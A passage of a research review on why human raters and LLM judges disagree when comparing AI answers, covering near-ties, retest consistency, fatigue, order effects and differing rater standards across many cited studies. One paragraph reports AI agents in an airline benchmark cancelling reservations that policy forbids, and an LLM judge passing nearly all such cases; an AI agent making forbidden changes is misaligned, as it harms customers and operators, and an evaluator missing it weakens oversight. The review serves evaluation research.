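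The sample is small, and the comparisons aren't independent because each ranking of four proposals produces three of them. Ma and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 30% to 58% for exact agreement and 86% to 94% for non-contradiction.

Two LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers, agreed exactly on 82% of the comparisons and made opposite choices on 7%. The two humans agreed exactly much less often, but chose opposite proposals only slightly more often.

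We can be less sure that the proposals really were near-ties. The first annotator may have read carefully and found no difference, or may have ranked proposals as equal to save effort. Perhaps both annotators saw the same small difference, but only one thought it large enough to matter. Any of these could happen even if the annotators agreed on what the systems had been asked to write.

### Agreement by size of the gap

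If near-ties lower agreement, raters should agree more as the gap in quality between two answers grows. Testing this requires measuring the gap without using the raters' votes, because an even split can also result from strong opposite preferences.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. In one, 22 raters split 11–11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US. Both summaries asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and one also asked about the best route. In the other, all 22 raters preferred a clear summary to a confusing one of a post about dating a married man. Two of the 22 raters chosen at random would agree 48% of the time on the first pair and 100% of the time on the second, although the models had the same task in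 both cases.

Gooding and Mansoor argue that the difference in quality between two answers strongly influences how much raters agree. Their explanation is convincing for the second pair. Raters may have split evenly on the first pair because the answers were nearly equal in quality, or because half wanted the question about the route and half thought it didn't belong.

The source of the answers is better evidence of the gap in quality between them. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement among the researchers on the summary project ranged from 65% to 80%, depending on the comparison. Agreement was lowest when both summaries came from the same model, generated with a setting that makes the output more random. It was highest when one summary came from a less advanced model and a person had written the other. In the model of a single choice, these rates correspond to gaps of about 1.2 and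 2.1 points. The researchers still disagreed about a fifth of the time on the easier comparisons, so either some of those pairs were also close in quality or something besides near-ties was causing disagreement.

More recent evidence comes from LLM judges rather than human raters. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people informally test AI models on their own tasks, and built an automated version for programming problems. LLM judges compared two models' answers from the point of view of a particular user, such as a beginner.

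The LLM judges agreed on 82% to 85% of comparisons in three match-ups: GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemini 3 Pro against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Agreement fell to 64% for Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B, two models from the same family that differ mainly in size.

Itzhak and colleagues also showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. When they counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, the share of ties between the two Qwen models on the original problems rose from 3–5% to 9–20%, depending on the user. In the other match-ups it stayed at 6% or below. Answers of nearly equal quality would produce this pattern, since their order can affect the verdict when little else separates them.

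One of the two judges in the Qwen match-up was Qwen3-14B, which may have favoured its own answers. The same judges agreed on 82% of comparisons between the Gemini and Gemma models, so the choice of judges doesn't explain the low agreement in the Qwen match-up unless Qwen3-14B was biased towards itself.

Six graduate students made the same kind of comparisons to check the LLM judges, and they agreed with one another 94% of the time on the original problems. Itzhak and colleagues had selected comparisons that were easier to annotate and on which at least two LLM judges agreed, which probably removed many near-ties. The students also judged on behalf of a described user, which may have contributed to their high agreement.

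### When a measured gap doesn't bring agreement

A study of persuasive writing is harder to reconcile with the idea that raters agree more when the gap in quality is larger. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each person judged ten pairs from a pool of 50 and had to choose one argument from each. Agreement was 56%, barely above chance. If opinion divided in the same proportion on every pair, that would mean a split of about 67–33.

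There is some evidence against near-ties as the explanation, even though the same model wrote all the arguments and they all supported the ban. An LLM judge's quality ratings differed consistently between arguments of this kind. Bamberger and colleagues could predict 76% of the variation in its ratings of new arguments from their length and the sequence of themes and rhetorical structures the model had followed. If people had seen these differences as clearly as they showed in the LLM judge's ratings, they should have agreed more often.

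But the LLM judge's ratings are an unreliable measure of the gap that people perceive. Its choice matched the human majority's on 72% of the pairs, so on about 14 of the 50 it picked the argument that most people found less persuasive. Length alone accounted for 48% of the variation in its ratings, and may have mattered less to the human participants. People could therefore find two arguments nearly equal when the judge rated them far apart, or prefer the one it rated lower.

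Bamberger and colleagues attribute the low human agreement to the subjectivity of persuasion. People may have had firm but different views about what makes an argument persuasive, or they may have found most of the pairs about equally convincing. The participants couldn't choose a tie, so we can't tell from their votes which explanation is right.

An older experiment shows that raters may miss even a difference in quality that researchers create deliberately. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes with planted errors. One of the bad answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowdworkers and experts with at least a master's degree compared the answers and could call a tie.

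Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Correct answers of about 100 words received a rating of 1091 from crowdworkers, and answers of the same length with several major factual errors received 1025. This 66-point gap gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings were 1162 and 892, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 83%.

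The same two answers can be a near-tie for crowdworkers and clearly unequal for experts. Kappa between the two groups was only 0.08 on the comparisons both judged. Wu and Aji suggest that the crowdworkers weren't checking facts. This is a more likely cause of the disagreement than different readings of simple questions such as how to deal with stress. Researchers therefore can't identify near-ties from the answers alone, because the size of the gap depends on what raters know and notice.

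### Disagreements that near-ties can't explain

Two raters who think a pair of answers is equal in quality, and who choose independently, will agree 50% of the time. Raters with strong and opposite preferences agree much less often. Suppose Ana sees a gap of three points in favour of answer A, and Ben sees a gap of three points in favour of B. Each chooses their favourite 95% of the time, so they agree only about 9% of the time. If the same two raters agree on far fewer than half of a large set of forced choices, near-ties alone can't explain it, and at least some of their preferences must be opposed.

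Such a conflict is harder to detect in a large group, where it can produce the same 50–50 split as a tie, as in the coffee simulation. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer would distinguish the two cases, since raters who see a near-tie should report weak preferences. The section on raters' standards covers how often strong and opposite preferences occur.

In the study of research proposals, the two annotators chose different proposals as more feasible in five of the 30 feasibility comparisons, although they could have ranked the proposals as equal. They may have had different ideas of what a research team could realistically do. But the rankings didn't record how strong their preferences were, so some of the five pairs could still have seemed nearly equal to them.

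Raters can disagree about a pair of answers even when one is slightly better. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, selected by how much raters had agreed. The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement learned more slowly than the others and was clearly less accurate on new comparisons, but it did improve with training. If those pairs had all been exact ties, the votes would have been random and the model would have had nothing to learn from them. The most accurate model was trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels, which is a reason for developers to keep some close pairs in their data.

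Differences in how raters read a request can also affect agreement more when the answers are close in quality. Suppose Ana's reading of a request adds one point to answer A, and Ben's adds one point to answer B. If the answers are otherwise equal, Ana and Ben agree 39% of the time. If A is also three points better for reasons they both care about, such as accuracy, Ana sees a gap of four points and Ben sees a gap of two. They then agree 87% of the time, although their readings differ as much as before. A rise in agreement as the gap grows therefore doesn't show that everyone read the request the same way.

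## Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters who disagree with each other would also disagree with their own choice if asked again a few days later. Agreement between raters should therefore be compared with retest agreement, which is how often raters repeat their own choice. If raters repeat their own choice 68% of the time, and two raters also agree with each other 68% of the time, their disagreement is not evidence that they read the request differently.

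If raters' views don't shift between the two sessions, their average agreement with one another on the same pairs can't exceed the retest rate, because stable differences between raters can only lower agreement. Bamberger and colleagues found 56% agreement on persuasive arguments. A retest rate near 56% on those arguments would suggest that raters' choices were unstable, while a rate near 100% would suggest that raters held firm but different opinions.

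### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest on comparisons of AI answers. The study examined whether people prefer answers that use remembered information about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to the participant's personal details and one without. Participants could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same.

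Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Because the slight preferences were inconsistent, the researchers left them out when they tested their reward model.

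These raters were also the requesters, so the changes in 32% of choices can't come from one person misunderstanding another. Someone may want something different after three days, or forget why they asked. But many of the changes could reflect weak preferences, and the lower agreement rate for slight preferences fits that explanation.

The sample is tiny, with 75 judgements from only ten people. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −7 to 37 points.

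The pairs weren't typical either. For each participant, an LLM ranked 100 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on personal details. A random selection would probably have included more near-ties and produced a lower retest rate. But people may be unusually unsure how much an AI system should use what it knows about them, so their choices on more ordinary differences might be steadier.

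The figure also depends on how ties are counted. In all 75 comparisons, the participant initially preferred one answer, and the researchers counted a repeat as consistent only if the participant preferred the same answer again. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counts as a change, though the researchers don't say this explicitly or report how many such moves there were. If half of the 24 changes were moves to a tie, participants who had a preference both times would have chosen the same answer in 51 of 63 cases, or 81%.

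This makes it hard to compare the 68% with agreement between people. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, cites the MT-Bench paper's human agreement rates, which are about 63% when ties count as a verdict and 81% without ties. The retest rule falls between these two because it leaves out comparisons that began as ties but counts later ties as changes. The 68% also can't apply to every project. InstructGPT's regular raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their average retest agreement on the same pairs should have been at least that high.

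### Responses without a settled preference

People may change their answers because they had no firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should check for this before combining raters' responses. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Zaller similarly argued in 1992 that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind.

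Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types:

- Non-attitudes. The rater has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- Constructed preferences. The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form a different one next time.
- Measurement artifacts. The response comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the answer.
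- Genuine preferences. The response reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though these may still be weak.

When raters without a real attitude compare two answers, the effect is the same as if they had found the answers nearly tied and picked one at random. A constructed preference is more like a standard that changes from one occasion to the next, and sometimes the rater's reading may change too. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that retests can't identify raters who differ from one another in how they understand "helpful" if each rater is consistent.

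Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets. In PRISM, people score AI answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request is. The researchers found pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent.

| Data set | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater | Average difference |
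|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

The items in a pair were often similar rather than identical, so these aren't retest rates. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same request and the same answer. In the other 71, the rater may have had good reason to give different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM, from 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

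The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and the two requests in each pair were not identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children a request was about. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Large differences were rare for two questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) and most common for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%). One rater scored the first reactor request at 100 and the second at 0.

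The reactor requests may not have been equivalent, though. The second received an average score 15 points lower than the first, whereas the averages within each of the other two pairs barely differed. Random inconsistency would not lower the average like this. The first request was about ignoring alarms and the second about maximising power output, which some raters may have thought was less dangerous. If so, part of this inconsistency comes from how people read the requests.

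### The 44 repeated cases

To remove such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 PRISM pairs in which one person had rated identical answers from the same model to the same request at least 15 points apart. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then classified each pair.

| Type | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
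| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the request | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use the classification to estimate how often people repeat a score. Some people also count more than once, since the three scores for "Hello" form three pairs.

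The classification depends largely on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But a rater might use the scale differently on different days, giving a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it and then 50 because it is unremarkable.

Changes in how harshly a rater scores matter less when the rater compares two answers. Someone who scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day will still prefer the same one. Inconsistent ratings on a 100-point scale therefore don't show that people's choices between answers are equally unstable.

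### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Less consistent raters tended to be more lenient. Inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with average harm score, and the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

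For this filter, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of that rater's scores. They didn't use repeated items. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a request for dangerous details can count as more inconsistent than one who gives both requests 90, even if the first rater would give the same scores next week. The first rater also has a lower average, which may explain some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

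The size of the effect is uncertain too. In simulations with five raters per request, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. A rate of 18.6% would imply a total of about 91 requests if it covers only the 17, or about 150 if it covers both counts. Dropping half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

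### Whether inattention is enough to explain it

Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters contradict themselves even when they pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. If inattention were the cause, making tasks clearer and removing careless raters should eliminate most of the inconsistency. The researchers add that it varies with the content and wording of the requests, so random error can't fully explain it. They also couldn't predict it well from raters' demographic, political or psychological traits.

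The reply doesn't rule out inattention. A rater can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting because nothing seems to depend on it, so inattention could also vary with content. The measurement artifacts in the classification already include raters who apparently hadn't read the answer. Whether raters have no preference or didn't look, they can give different verdicts without understanding the request differently, so their disagreement alone isn't evidence of different readings.

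Annotators can recognise some of their own mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items, each pairing a text with a statement to judge against it, and explained their labels. They later checked their own and one another's explanations. Fewer items had more than one label after the annotators rejected some of their own explanations, and fewer still after they checked each other's. The study concludes that apparent differences of opinion often conceal errors, although one annotator's rejection of another's explanation may itself be a difference of opinion.

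Basic retests are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is too few to judge an individual precisely. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeated items, their true consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The average across all 500 repeats would be much more reliable.

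### Fatigue, order and time on task

No published experiment seems to measure whether raters' choices between AI answers become less consistent as they tire. The clearest figures come from a study of tweet labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

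The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. This may indicate that they were labelling without much thought. But given the overall mix of labels in this data set, tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6, so a change in the mix of tweets could account for some of the increase.

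Faster labeling didn't explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of this change came before agreement fell sharply. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about.

Agreement was more closely related to how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams spread the later work over more days. The long gaps were mostly in the later batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of fatigue. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may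 have been sitting together and talking.

A rater's standard can shift from one day to another without changing gradually. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of the possible labels was "annoying". When they unknowingly saw an example again, one annotator gave it the same label in 61 of 80 cases (76%) and the other in 67 of 80 (84%). The second annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, whereas fatigue would more likely have changed it gradually.

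The order of items can also affect ratings. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts, they tended to rate the next ones as less subjective. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect could make people with identical views disagree. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in studies of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how the labelling interface affects training data, the researchers also suspected order and fatigue effects but had not tested for them.

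Two studies of people comparing AI-written texts offer indirect evidence. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said that fatigue would have changed their judgements and two said "maybe". The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 for another. Each pair contained about 1,000 words, so finishing in 108 seconds would require reading more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent scoring the stories on six qualities. The researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace had stayed steady. A steady pace makes erratic rushing less likely, but a retest would better show whether the annotator's choices were consistent.

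In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowdworkers compare answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To track what the crowdworkers read, the researchers blurred the text and had them uncover it with the mouse. The crowdworkers often skipped the later parts of the answers, and went back to the request in only 26% of comparisons. A rater who skips the end of an answer may miss an error that another rater catches, even if both understand the request the same way.

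de Langis and colleagues also found that agreement was lower when raters spent longer reading, probably because close or confusing comparisons take more time. Quick choices are therefore not necessarily careless ones. Each person judged only ten pairs, too few to test the effects of a long session.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer emotionally validating answers, and predicts that this preference grows with their exposure to the material. The hypothesis is untested. If it is right, strain could raise agreement between raters by pushing them all towards the same kind of answer.

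### Disagreement that persists on a retest

Self-agreement is sometimes very high. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave recurring phrases the same analysis 99% to 100% of the time, even weeks or months apart. A fixed set of grammatical labels left little room for arbitrary variation. A second annotator might have applied the labels differently but just as consistently.

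Other studies report both retest agreement and agreement with another rater. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human scores for the contributions behind 50 research papers correlated at 0.89 with a second round of human scores and at 0.87 with scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are close, so any stable differences between the people and the model are small. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the correlation was 0.79 between annotators' first and second scores and about 0.67 between different annotators. Dividing 0.67 by 0.79, a standard correction for unreliable measurements, gives an estimated correlation of 0.85 between the annotators' stable views. Inconsistency therefore explains much, but not all, of their disagreement.

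In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found signs of stable disagreement about AI answers. Eight people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers to the same request were. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, rated similarity in meaning and form separately. In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the answers in the opposite order.

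| Quality rated | Same score on the repeat | Within one point on the repeat | Two raters within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

The raters never moved more than one point from their own earlier score, but two raters differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of comparisons. When scoring meaning, they repeated their exact scores most often but had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with one another. Each quality had only 24 repeats, and the delay was short enough for people to remember their scores, so it remains uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. The raters were also judging similarity rather than which answer was better, so they may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

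The most extreme case involves automatic evaluators. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested an LLM judge on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The judge read each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. The judge's inconsistency can therefore explain very little of its disagreement with the benchmark.

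In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow them to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one and marks this as a failure. The conversation is polite and smooth, and the LLM judge passes it. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change like this, and the judge passed at least 10, even when Im gave it the policy document. The customer's request is clear, and the two verdicts differ because one method checks the database and the other reads the conversation. Disagreement can therefore be almost perfectly stable without any difference in how the request is read.

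## Raters who judge by different standards

Two raters can read a request the same way, choose carefully and still prefer opposite answers every time, because they value different qualities. These differences persist when raters are retested, so they are the main alternative to different readings as an explanation for stable disagreement. They also seem more common than different readings. *Diverging Preferences* sorted disagreements about AI answers by cause and found unclear requests in about a fifth of cases and differences over length in about two fifths.

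### How different weights reverse a choice

One request in their data asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses considerations such as style in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the requester wants help choosing a gift, and that the long answer is three points better on depth and the short one three points better on brevity. But Ana counts brevity double and Ben counts depth double. Ana therefore scores the short answer three points higher overall (2 × 3 − 3), and Ben scores the long answer three points higher. Under the earlier model of a single choice, they agree with each other on only 9% of pairs like this one, although each repeats their own choice on 91%. Their weights would matter less if one answer also had a serious flaw that both cared about.

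Raters can also weigh caution differently. Another requester asks which concepts to use in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model refuses, and another calls the question fascinating and answers it. Two raters can understand what the requester wants and still disagree about whether an AI system should provide it.

A single vote or score doesn't show how much weight a rater gave each criterion. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score AI answers for overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important, and had a different group mark ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. These results are averages over many raters, so they don't show how much individual raters differed in what they valued.

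### Whether raters keep to their own standards

If standards explain stable disagreement, a rater should weigh the features of an answer similarly from one request to the next. There is some evidence that raters do. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a method for finding features, such as informality, that predict which answers people choose. On one data set, the researchers predicted choices better when they gave each rater separate weights for the more subjective features. This would not have helped if raters' weights had changed at random with every request.

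Annotators also have lasting habits in other tasks. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines the four annotators of VariErr NLI, who judged statements against short texts. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Their written explanations also differed, for example in length and in how often they quoted the text.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports how seven students compared pairs of AI-written stories. Any two students agreed on which story they preferred overall only 51.9% of the time. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 48 of the 60 pairs and another in only 22. Coin flips would almost never produce a gap that large, so these two students probably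 had different and fairly stable tastes.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to students giving different weights to the qualities of a story. The students chose which story they preferred overall and which was better on each of five qualities, including empathy, engagement and authenticity. Two students' overall preferences depended more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to a wider range of qualities. For six of the seven students, the kappa between their overall preference and the quality that best matched it was between 0.47 and 0.83, which is too high for random clicking.

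Different weights can't fully explain the disagreement. If the students had perceived the stories alike and only weighed the qualities differently, they would have agreed about which story was more authentic. They agreed on authenticity 52.5% of the time, and no more than 59.2% of the time on any quality, even though every page had definitions of all five qualities at the top.

Ratings of individual qualities may also match overall preference simply because a student who has already chosen a favourite story rates it higher on every quality. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed raters answers that a model had written for different requests. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the request.

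### The ten causes in *Diverging Preferences*

*Diverging Preferences* covers a much wider range of requests, most of them from real users of AI systems. Its researchers used two existing data sets:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair and could call a tie, a slight preference or a strong one.
- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. The raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

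The researchers selected pairs of answers where raters disagreed about which was better, leaving out those where every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. This left 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement.

| Cause | Example from the study | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
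|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | The long and short answers about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
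| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | The video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
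| Errors | False claims that some raters miss or take less seriously | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are shares of the diverging pairs. Disagreements involving an underspecified request made up about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2.

A pair of answers can count under more than one cause, so each column adds up to more than 160%. For example, a long answer often has more headings as well, and a pair with a refusal can count once for the reason for refusing (safety or capabilities) and again for the type of comparison. MultiPref includes requests from an Anthropic data set about harmful behaviour, which probably explains why safety and competing refusals appear there but not in the HelpSteer2 sample.

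The samples were small. The researchers developed their list of causes using 100 diverging pairs from each data set, and three of the researchers then sorted another 50 pairs from each. Even in a sample of 100, a figure of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

The three researchers agreed with one another moderately well. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. People rarely match a whole set of causes by chance, so two researchers probably named exactly the same causes on about six pairs in ten. When overlapping sets got partial credit, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

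A bigger limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the requests and answers, and the raters may have had different reasons. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show how much length contributes to disagreement, the researchers would have to sort the pairs that raters agreed on in the same way and compare the two groups.

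The same limitation affects underspecified requests. The study uses this label when the two answers address different but valid interpretations of the request. But in the database example, all the raters may have thought the requester wanted a simulation, and some may have preferred the other answer because it was friendlier. Raters may also have read a request differently in cases where the study attributes their disagreement to another cause, such as complexity. The figures of 20% and 22% are therefore estimates of how often an unclear request could explain the disagreement. The share of raters who actually read the request differently could be higher or lower.

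### How much noise remains

The researchers argue that most of these disagreements come from individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat them as simple noise. This seems to conflict with the three-day retest, where people changed their preference in about a third of comparisons, but the selection of pairs explains much of the conflict. *Diverging Preferences* left out disagreements in which every preference was slight, and near-ties and unsettled opinions would mostly produce slight preferences. Slight preferences were also less stable than strong ones in the retest, though the sample was small.

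The 20% figure also covers only the disagreements that passed the filter. If the excluded disagreements were mostly noise, a smaller share of all rater disagreements would involve an underspecified request.

Some of the pairs in the study probably reflect noise, because the study kept a pair if just one rater had a strong preference, even if everyone on the other side had only a slight one. Raters on both sides had strong preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs (about 28% of its diverging pairs) and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs (about 63% of its diverging pairs).

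Even when raters strongly prefer opposite answers, the cause can be carelessness. Suppose one MultiPref vote in ten is a random click on the five-point scale. Then one vote in 50 is an accidental strong preference for the worse answer, and with four raters, about 8% of pairs have at least one such vote. If another rater strongly prefers the better answer, the raters appear to disagree sharply.

The study's experiments with reward models give better evidence that the disagreement isn't pure noise. The researchers trained models to predict a range of opinions about each answer instead of a single score, then tested whether they could identify pairs of answers on which raters had strong and opposite preferences. Given one such pair and one other pair, the best models picked the divisive one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than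 the 50% expected by chance. If careless clicks fell equally on all pairs, no model could predict from the text where raters would disagree. But the success rate is modest, and some content may be harder to judge, so the result doesn't show that different standards caused all the disagreement.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowdworker judgments in MultiPref, where two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

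The reversals alone don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because independent errors could produce almost the same figure. If all four raters shared one standard and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous, ignoring ties.

Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by near-ties. The majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality (51%) as when they were close (48%). If near-ties explained the disagreement, the verdicts should have differed more often when the models were close. But a much better model can still give a poor answer to some requests, so the gap between models is only a rough guide to the gap between two answers.

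### Raters who understand the rating criteria differently

Some raters appear to have different standards because they understand the researchers' question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" as an example. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and a retest wouldn't reveal the difference.

Suppose a student writes to an AI system that they hate their university course but are afraid to tell their father, and asks what they could do. Two raters, Ana and Ben, both think the student wants a practical way forward. Ana takes the researchers' word "helpful" to mean informative and picks the answer with the clearer plan. Ben takes it to mean supportive and picks the kinder answer. They disagree about what the researchers asked, so a clearer message from the student would not have prevented the disagreement.

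If Ben instead thought the student mainly wanted sympathy, he would be reading the request differently. His vote would be the same either way, but a researcher could tell the cases apart by asking him what he thought the student wanted and what he took "helpful" to mean.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalising the AI system may be appropriate when raters have different values, but that researchers should improve the question when raters understand a criterion differently. A system personalised to Ben's votes would learn to be supportive with him, although he may only have been trying to follow the instructions.

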